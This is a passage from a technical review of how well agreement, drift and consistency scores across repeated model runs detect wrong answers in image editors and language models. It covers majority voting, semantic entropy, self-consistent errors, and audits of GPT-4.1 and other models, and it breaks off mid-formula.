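Wang and colleagues disagree with *The Drift Kernel* about the cause of drift. They ran one loop with only the encoder and decoder and another with only the diffusion transformer, the network that does the editing. The transformer caused most of the slow change in colour and overall structure, while the encoder and decoder mainly affected fine detail. FLUX.2's average LPIPS fell from 0.46 to 0.32 when they kept its latent between rounds instead of decoding and re-encoding the picture each time. Both parts therefore seem to contribute, the transformer probably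 more. The derivation in *The Drift Kernel* does not model the network that removes the noise before decoding, so it could not have shown such an effect.

Unwanted change also occurs during real edits. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 requests for which people had marked the area to change. After one call, the PSNR outside that area was 12.1 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. Feeding outputs back into the editor lowered it to 9.9 dB. Much of the damage came from running the editor on small images. On a subset of the requests, a single call scored 22.3 dB at the editor's preferred resolution and 12.2 dB at the smaller size. In one example, the loop also zoomed in on the scene, which raises pixel error in the same way as the shifted stripes.

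The picture from each round needs to be compared with the original, because comparing it only with the previous round's picture can hide gradual drift. If a check allows a change of 0.02 per round, the picture can drift by 0.2 over ten rounds and still pass every check.

Quality scores that rate a picture without comparing it to the original can miss drift, so they can't replace that comparison. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) told Google's Nano Banana Pro to make an exact copy of a picture, then a copy of the copy, for 100 steps. The pictures began to degrade quickly after about 5 to 10 steps. In a grid of cartoon faces, eyes with four colours soon had only two. Only 2 of 23 such scores consistently detected the damage. For one picture, BRISQUE, a popular score on which lower is better, improved from 34.1 for the clean original to −9.8 for a noisy copy after 20 steps.

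### Contraction rate and drift floor

Under repeated feedback, the distance from the original tends to rise and then level off. Łapacz and Pawlak describe this curve with two numbers. They start from a real sample Z₀, generate Z₁ from it, then Z₂ from Z₁, and so on with fixed settings. δ_t is the distance between Z₀ and Z_t. The contraction rate λ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the curve levels off, with smaller values meaning sooner. The drift floor δ_∞ is the level it reaches. If every round adds the same error ε, then

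δ_{t+1} = λ δ_t + ε

δ_∞ = ε / (1 − λ)

Starting from δ₀ = 0 with ε = 0.04, two contraction rates give very different curves:

| λ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.261 | 0.40 |

The two curves are identical after one round, so a tester could not distinguish them with a single null edit. To estimate λ, the tester divides one increase in distance by the one before it. In the first row, the distance rises by 0.02 and then by 0.01, so λ is 0.5. The later increases add up to another 0.01, which puts the floor at 0.08. Real measurements are noisy, so fitting a curve to many rounds is better. Both λ and the floor are needed, because a model that replaced the picture in the first round and then stopped changing it would level off immediately, but far from the original.

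For text, the model reads a fixed window of tokens, writes the next few, and drops the same number from the start of the window. With a window of 100 tokens and 20 new ones per round, no original token remains after five rounds. The tester compares the new tokens with the real document's tokens at the same positions. Suppose the average share that differs is 0.25 in the first round, 0.375 in the second and 0.4375 in the third. Then λ and the floor are both 0.5, so about half of the tokens would eventually differ. Łapacz and Pawlak derive their formulas for diffusion models, so for text λ and the floor only describe how this share changes over the rounds.

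Samples from the training data drifted more slowly than unseen samples in diffusion models, language models and image models that generate token by token. In small diffusion models trained on 100 to 10,000 pictures, unseen pictures ended 1.5 to 2 times as far from their starting point as training pictures did. More than 90% of the unseen pictures ended closer to the training set than they started.

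In another test, they hid 60% of each picture before starting the loop, then checked whether the final output was closer to the original than to any of ten other pictures of the same class. This succeeded for 31% of training pictures and 7% of unseen ones. Random guessing would succeed 9% of the time, so for unseen pictures the model recovered the class but not the particular picture.

The drift curve can therefore help an auditor tell whether a sample was in the training data. Adding it to existing tests improved detection in 118 of 122 combinations of test and model, when the auditor accepted false alarms on 1% of unseen samples. The share of training samples detected rose from 1.4% to 26.7% for one weak test on a diffusion model, but only from 44.4% to 47.3% for the strongest test on another image model. Using the same number of calls on separately altered copies of the sample gave smaller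 gains or made detection worse.

### Memorised examples

A low drift floor may simply mean that the model has memorised the example. In the theory of Łapacz and Pawlak, λ = 1 − σ²m, where σ is the noise strength and m measures how sharply the model's probability peaks at the example. Stronger memorisation raises m, which lowers λ and tends to lower the floor. The formula doesn't measure the example's quality, so a blurred photograph, or a web page that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, can be very stable if the model has memorised it. For a private medical image, a low floor is a warning sign that the model may have memorised it.

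An editor that always returned its input unchanged would have a floor of zero but be useless. Such an editor can also score well on similarity to a correct result. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the untouched originals had a similarity of 0.868 to the correct edited pictures, while the model's direct edits scored 0.666. To compare two editors' floors fairly, a tester needs pictures that neither model saw in training, such as new photographs, and a separate check that each editor makes the requested changes.

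## Testing whether agreement predicts correct answers

A stability score can help identify wrong answers only if correct answers tend to be more stable. Testing this requires a set of questions with known answers.

### The argument for the most common answer

A calculation usually has one right result and many possible wrong ones. If runs make different mistakes, their answers differ, while the runs without mistakes all give the same answer. The most common answer is then likely to be right, even if fewer than half of the runs give it.

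The classic form of this argument is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Jurors vote independently for one of two verdicts, and each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above 1/2, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows, and if p is below 1/2, that chance falls towards 0. With more than two possible answers, p can be lower because, according to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), the right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one.

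Repeated runs are independent only in the sense that, with the question and settings fixed, each is a new draw from the same distribution. That distribution comes from one set of weights and one body of training data, so more runs give a better estimate of the model's most probable answer but no new evidence about the question. The condition on p also has to hold for each question separately. A model with an average accuracy of 80% might be right in every run on four questions out of five and wrong in every run on the fifth, in which case voting would not change its accuracy.

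### More runs on three questions

Suppose a model answers questions about a tunnel, a canal and a harbour, each with one right year and two wrong ones.

| Question | Right year | Wrong year | Other wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Canal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Harbour | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The next table gives the chance that a vote returns the right year, with ties broken at random. The last column is the average for a test split equally between questions like the canal question and questions like the harbour question.

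| Runs | Tunnel | Canal | Harbour | Canal and harbour mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Voting converges on the right year for the tunnel and on a wrong year for the canal. The agreement rate settles at 0.45 in both cases, so even with unlimited runs, an agreement score would not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

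Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that the convergence is exponential in both directions. If the right answer has probability p, the most probable wrong answer has probability q < p, and there are m possible answers, then after b runs

P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) × [1 − (√p − √q)²]^b

This bound falls below 5% at 10 runs for the harbour and at 587 for the tunnel, although about 210 are enough for the tunnel in practice. A narrow lead therefore needs far more runs than most people would do.

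### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In the mixed test, accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.65 and then falls towards 0.50. Accuracy on the harbour questions rises mostly within the first few runs. Accuracy on the canal questions falls slowly, because the wrong year has only a small lead, and it keeps falling after the harbour gains have ended.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this pattern when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions. They call a question easy if voting would eventually give the right answer and hard if it would not. For questions with two possible answers, they also derive the best number of votes. If a share a of the questions is easy, with a chance p₁ of a right answer in one run, and the rest are hard, with a chance p₂, then

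K* = 2 ln[ (a / (1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

With a = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.4, K* is 5.4. The calculated accuracies with one, three, five and seven votes are 0.600, 0.624, 0.630 and 0.628, so five is best. Accuracy rises and then falls only if p₁ + p₂ > 1 and enough of the questions are easy, which here means more than a third. One version of the paper prints the condition on the share of easy questions backwards, which must be an error because accuracy could only fall if there were no easy questions.

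Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on most questions falls, if larger gains on fewer questions outweigh the losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over all 64 samples instead of taking one raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. Both models are small, and Llama was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

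### How often wrong answers coincide

Li and Long sampled nine solutions to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer appeared more often than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but less often than a wrong one on 6.6% of the problems. The limit of 1,024 tokens per solution may have cut some solutions short and raised these figures.

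To measure scatter directly, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

In the bridge example, six of the seven wrong answers are 1932 and one is 1930, so C = 30/42, or 0.71.

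Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with themselves, switching the written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times. These are the averages for the 32-billion-parameter model, over questions with at least two wrong answers:

| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Wrong answers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open answers | 0.49 | 0.30 | close to 0 |
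| AIME mathematics, open answers | 0.19 | 0.10 | close to 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

Wrong answers were very unevenly spread, especially in multiple-choice tests, and reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. This likelihood rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five tests. Because reasoning also leaves errors on fewer and perhaps harder questions, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The likelihood still rose in all nine comparisons where this was possible.

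This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

### Choosing what to label

To test a stability score, a tester collects questions like those the system will receive, computes the score from repeated runs, and labels the answers as right or wrong without looking at the scores. The tester must also decide whether each label describes one output or the majority answer. If six of ten runs are right, the majority answer is right, but a randomly chosen output is wrong 40% of the time.

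The correlation between agreement and correctness can depend on which outputs are labelled. In one case in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement had a correlation of 0.21 with the correctness of the majority answer. Its correlation with accuracy on individual samples was 0.12, not clearly different from zero. The label should describe the output that people will use. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, computed semantic entropy from ten samples but labelled a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1.

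A score that distinguishes between questions may not distinguish between answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured the margin between the chosen option and the runner-up at the moment Qwen2.5-7B gave its answer. Across all questions, this margin exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of the right samples and 76.2% of the wrong ones. Between right and wrong samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin is therefore a weak predictor of which questions a model will get right, and it gives no detectable help in choosing between conflicting answers to one question.

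### A worked test

Suppose a tester asks eight questions ten times each and labels each question's majority answer correct or incorrect. The table lists the questions from highest to lowest agreement rate. Each row's coverage is the share of questions the system answers if it withholds its answers to all questions below that row.

| Agreement rate | Majority answer | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
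|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | right | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | wrong | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | right | 37.5% | 33% |
| 0.7 | right | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 62.5% | 40% |
| 0.5 | right | 75% | 33% |
| 0.4 | wrong | 87.5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | wrong | 100% | 50% |

Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher agreement rate in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

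Calibration error measures how far a score is from the actual chance of being right. The usual version, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins and averages the gap between accuracy and score:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

The top four questions have an average agreement rate of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.10. The bottom four have an average of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0.25, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is therefore 0.15. Halving every agreement rate would change the ECE but not the AUROC, because the order would stay the same.

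Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate a user would see at each threshold. Answering only the half of the questions with the highest agreement reduces the error rate from 50% to 25% here. Answering only the top quarter brings it back to 50%, because one of the wrong answers has an agreement rate of 0.9. The eight error rates average 0.34, compared with 0.18 for a perfect ranking of the same answers. Some researchers plot accuracy instead and report the area under that curve (AURAC), which would be about 0.66 here. Unlike the AUROC, this area depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy.

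Eight questions are enough to show the method but too few to judge a score. Even with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.82.

The same calculations work on published results that group questions by agreement. Bahuguna reports how often the majority answer was right in three bins:

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
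| 0.25 to 0.50 | 19 of 56 | 24 of 79 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 23 of 83 | 28 of 84 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 31 of 59 | 10 of 35 |

If every question in a bin is given the same score, the AUROC is 0.58 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. Agreement therefore predicted correctness weakly for Qwen and no better than chance for Llama, although finer scores might do slightly better. If the score is the midpoint of each bin, the calibration error is about 0.26 for both models. Even in the highest bin, where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, only 53% of Qwen's majority answers were right.

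A score or threshold looks better than it is when its error rate is measured on the same questions used to choose it. Li and Long tested this with 25 ways of prompting GPT-4.1 mini and combining its answers. In each trial, they picked the way that made the fewest errors on 150 questions and calculated the usual 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining questions exceeded that limit in 22.5% of the trials, more than four times the intended 5%. Measuring the final error rate on a separate set of labelled questions avoids this problem.

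### Self-consistency decoding

Self-consistency decoding applies the voting argument to problems that need reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning in 40 samples, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. They compared this with a single output at temperature zero. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the votes averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment:

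| Model | One output | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Voting helped on almost every arithmetic and common-sense test, and five to ten samples gave most of the gain. Varied reasoning seems to have been important. When the researchers gave LaMDA the worked examples in 40 different orders and took one temperature-zero output for each, voting reached only 19.2% on GSM8K.

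Wang and colleagues also found that agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. GSM8K suits the method because its answers are numbers, so mistakes can lead to many different results. The models they tested are very old, but the study is good evidence that voting works when its conditions hold.

### The consistency hypothesis

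Many scores assume that right outputs resemble the other outputs more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements about the outputs for one question:

- **Sim-Correct:** right outputs resemble other right outputs more than wrong outputs resemble right ones.
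- **Sim-Separate:** right outputs resemble one another more than wrong outputs resemble one another.
- **Sim-Any:** right outputs resemble all the other outputs more than wrong outputs do.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to a score, because a system can compute it without knowing which outputs are right.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on three data sets for question answering, two for summarisation and three for writing database queries. They drew 30 outputs for each item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and mostly compared them by Jaccard overlap. They counted an answer or summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference text, and a query as correct if it returned the same data as the reference query.

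All three statements held on average in every data set, with the largest differences for Sim-Correct. But for answers and summaries, part of the result follows from the method, because two outputs that share many words with the same reference will often share words with each other. The database queries are better evidence because their labels came from running the queries. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treated pairs of outputs as independent although each output appears in many pairs.

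The mixture of temperatures may also have strengthened the effect, since outputs at high temperatures are probably more varied and more often wrong. In a separate comparison on question answering, the effect was weaker when all samples came from a temperature of 0.25. It was also weaker on two of the query data sets for a model with extra training on such queries, perhaps because that model's wrong queries varied less.

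Xiao and colleagues then used an output's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. These are the AUROC values for the geometric mean, which a single low similarity can pull down sharply, and for two rivals:

| Score | Conversation questions (CoQA) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Database queries (Spider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other outputs | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
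| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Another competing method, based on a graph of similarities, got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. Values so far below 0.5 probably mean that its score measured uncertainty and had the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, so the new score's lead over that method would be much smaller than in the published table.

### Semantic entropy and its rivals

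The 2024 evaluation by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* covered six models and five data sets, with 400 test questions from each data set. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Showing the model the sampled alternatives and then asking whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states gave 0.687.

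The researchers counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy is not designed to detect. They also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given those passages. The result therefore applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory.

*OpenHalDet* reports less favourable results. The benchmark compares 16 detection methods on 17 data sets and four main models, with five samples per question at temperature 1. Every method scores the same outputs, which GPT-4o mini labels by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models, averaged over up to eight question-answering data sets and two sets of mathematics problems.

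| Method | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 14B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Token probabilities of one output | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
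| SAPLMA, trained on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Sampling-based methods often did no better on these tasks than the token probabilities of one output, even though they require more computation. Their ranking also changed with the model. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT did better than word overlap for Llama but much worse for Qwen. On summaries, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing for both models.

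SAPLMA learned from labelled examples in the same data set as the test questions, an advantage the sampling methods did not have. In the *Nature* study, a similar classifier became less accurate when its training questions came from other data sets.

Several differences could explain why semantic entropy did so much worse than in 2024. *OpenHalDet* uses half as many samples, different models and a wider range of tasks. In mathematics, the outputs include the reasoning, and two solutions with the same answer rarely entail each other line by line. The method may therefore put nearly every sample in its own group, even when their answers match. Comparing only the final answers, as self-consistency decoding does, avoids this problem.

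A score can even rank wrong answers as more reliable than right ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 responses from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy and two other methods gave right answers a higher risk score than wrong ones. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3 8B, a higher probability for the answer indicated that it was correct with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. No AUROC in *OpenHalDet*'s summary table is below 0.5, although many are only just above it, so the benchmark may have reversed the scores that ranked answers the wrong way round. To do the same, a user needs labelled answers from the model and task in question.

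## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Scores that only compare a model's runs with each other cannot detect errors that the model repeats across runs, such as saying in all ten runs that the bridge opened in 1932 when it opened in 1934.

### How common these errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors by comparing one answer generated at temperature zero with 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. The first answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all 15 samples match its meaning, according to an entailment test in both directions. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error.

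Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a single token decides the year, with probabilities of 0.8 for 1932 and 0.2 for 1934 at temperature 1. The chance that all 15 samples give 1932 is 0.8^15, or about 4%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of 1932 rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 40%. Counts of self-consistent errors from studies with different settings are therefore not comparable.

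Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but repeating a question could expose a smaller share of them.

The researchers then tested how well existing methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two data sets.

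| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If the labels and the score came from the same samples, every self-consistent error would have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. A right answer with zero entropy would tie with these errors, which counts as half, and any other right answer would rank as more uncertain than them, which counts as zero. The AUROC would then be half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it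 could never exceed 0.5. The two results slightly above 0.5 probably come from differences between the samples used for the labels and those used for the score.

### Evidence from outside the samples

The last row of the table is the method that Tan and colleagues propose, a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. One probe predicts from the first model's hidden state whether the answer is wrong, another predicts it from the verifier's, and the final score is a weighted average:

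score = (1 − λ) × s_model + λ × s_verifier

The weight λ was chosen on separate validation data. The gain was larger when the probes were tested on a data set they had not been trained on, where the average AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

The gain depends on the verifier. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered, its own probe reached 0.825. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B the best λ was 1, so the first model's hidden state contributed nothing and the verifier alone reached 0.869. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the verifier being more capable, and less from it making different mistakes. The method also needs labelled answers for training and access to the hidden states of both models.

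For models behind a commercial service, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model's token probabilities instead. Five models were tested on choosing a tool and its settings. The more often a model's five samples were unanimous, the less well their agreement predicted correctness (correlation −0.96). On one set of problems, about 95% of the sample sets were unanimous. Agreement cannot rank the problems with unanimous samples, but the second model's probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.72 on them.

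Another option is to challenge the answer by asking again with retrieved evidence against it in the prompt. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), the first answers to medical exam questions were unanimous on 55% to 59% of the questions in three tests, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% were wrong. When challenged, wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. This helps only modestly. If 18 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, and a challenge changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, then about four wrong answers and three right ones would change, and 14 wrong answers would remain.

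### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

The largest of these studies of repeated answers is Kaihua Ding's July 2026 audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* For the audit, 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, and AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They compared the nano model with the mini model, mini with and without written reasoning, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. An average of 2.5 people covered each question in each condition.

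Across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation between the agreement rate and the correctness of the majority answer was between 0.20 and 0.59. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average agreement, GPQA | Majority wrong, all GPQA questions | Majority wrong, agreement of at least 80% | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
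| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 0.79 | 42% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least informative about whether they were correct. Its answers reached 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Trusting only these answers would have cut the error rate by just four percentage points.

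Many of the errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were right) for every runner who asked.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options in two random ways and drew 50 answers for each order. The majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D in only 15% or 16% of cases, whatever it contained. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The low rate of choosing D does not easily explain that fall, because each letter was the right answer to 12 of the 48 questions in the original order. The fall could be partly chance, since the intervals overlap, or the training data may have included the questions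 in their original order.

A smaller check, in which three Claude models each answered the same 48 questions ten times, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most consistent answers, with an average agreement of 0.94, but 36% of its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of only two questions.

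Ding also used the saved answers to simulate two uses of agreement. Stopping once a consensus formed reduced the number of answers per question from 50 to 19.8, with the same error rate. Sending questions with low agreement from a cheap model to an expensive one worked less well. The best version was 36% accurate, compared with 34% for sending questions at random and 40% for always using mini. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini, so passing it the hard questions wasted money. The paper labels these accuracies as GPQA, but they match the average of both tests.

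The audit has several weaknesses. The main data cover one family of older models, and nobody recorded the exact versions. In a repeat with dated versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini and equally accurate, but the repeat was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. The people who ran the audit took the same course and may have shared code. Some GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which makes a right answer look like a confident error.

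### How much a fixed preference explains

An agreement rate of 0.9 on a wrong answer could mean simply that the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.9 whenever it meets the question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far this explanation goes, using Ding's data. Their method works on batches, each holding one runner's 50 answers to one question:

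1. Set aside a batch whose most common answer is wrong.
2. From the other batches for the same question, estimate the chance of the right answer and of each wrong one.
3. Simulate many new batches by drawing answers independently with those chances, and keep those whose most common answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

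Suppose the other batches for the bridge question give 1932 in 60% of answers, 1934 in 30% and 1930 in 10%. Simulated batches will have an agreement rate of about 0.6. If the real batch's rate is also 0.6, the ratio is 1 and a fixed preference explains all the agreement. If the real batch's rate is 0.8, the ratio is 0.75.

| Data | Share explained by a fixed preference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, GPQA | 81–93% |
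| GPT-4.1 family, AIME | 59–78% |
| Five open models, both tests | 100–106% |

For the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the average agreement in wrong batches is about 0.87, and fixed preferences reproduce 0.79. If the simulation instead spreads wrong answers evenly over the options, it reproduces only 34% to 55% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 family. The values slightly above 100% come from noise in the estimated preferences, and simulated data with no other effect showed the same excess.

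Up to 41% of the agreement on AIME remains unexplained. Separate calls can't influence one another, so the remainder probably comes from something shared by the calls within a batch but not across batches. The runner's prompt is an obvious candidate, since one prompt may lead the model to a particular wrong number and another prompt to a different one. A simulation that let preferences vary between batches produced more than enough agreement to account for the remainder.

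The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models is hard to interpret for the same reason. The GPT-4.1 batches all came from runners with their own prompts, while the open models' batches all came from a single procedure, with one prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four batches of 32 answers per question. The difference could therefore come from the model family or the procedure. The procedure seems more likely, because independent draws with a fixed prompt and fixed settings should give a ratio close to 1 for any model. Running GPT-4.1 through the same procedure would show which is responsible.

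Either way, the result shows that more runs of the same prompt would mostly repeat the same preference, as with the vote that converges on the wrong year for the canal. It does not explain where the preference comes from.

### Whether other models make the same mistakes

A second model could expose a repeated error by giving a different answer, but three studies seem to disagree about how often this happens. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. In Ding's audit, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60%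 of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where most questions had ten options and chance would give 13%.

These percentages have different denominators. Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions, and model B gets 60 of them right and 40 wrong. On 24 of those 40, B gives A's wrong answer at least once, and on 10 of those 24 it does so in every run. By Tan and colleagues' measure, the overlap is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Among the questions that both models get wrong, B matches A at least once on 24 out of 40, or 60%.

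The answer format matters too. Tan's questions had open answers, so models could be wrong in many different ways, while two models that miss a question with four options have only three wrong answers to choose from. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on the same GPQA questions in both formats. There were some questions that every model got wrong with open answers, but almost none with four options, probably in part because some of the 67 models would pick the right letter by luck.

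Models resembled each other more if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were both accurate. Kim and colleagues found that the link with accuracy held after allowing for the other factors. Wrong answer keys may contribute to this link, since two accurate models that answer a mislabelled question correctly count as making the same mistake.

Choosing a model from another family may therefore help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

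FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

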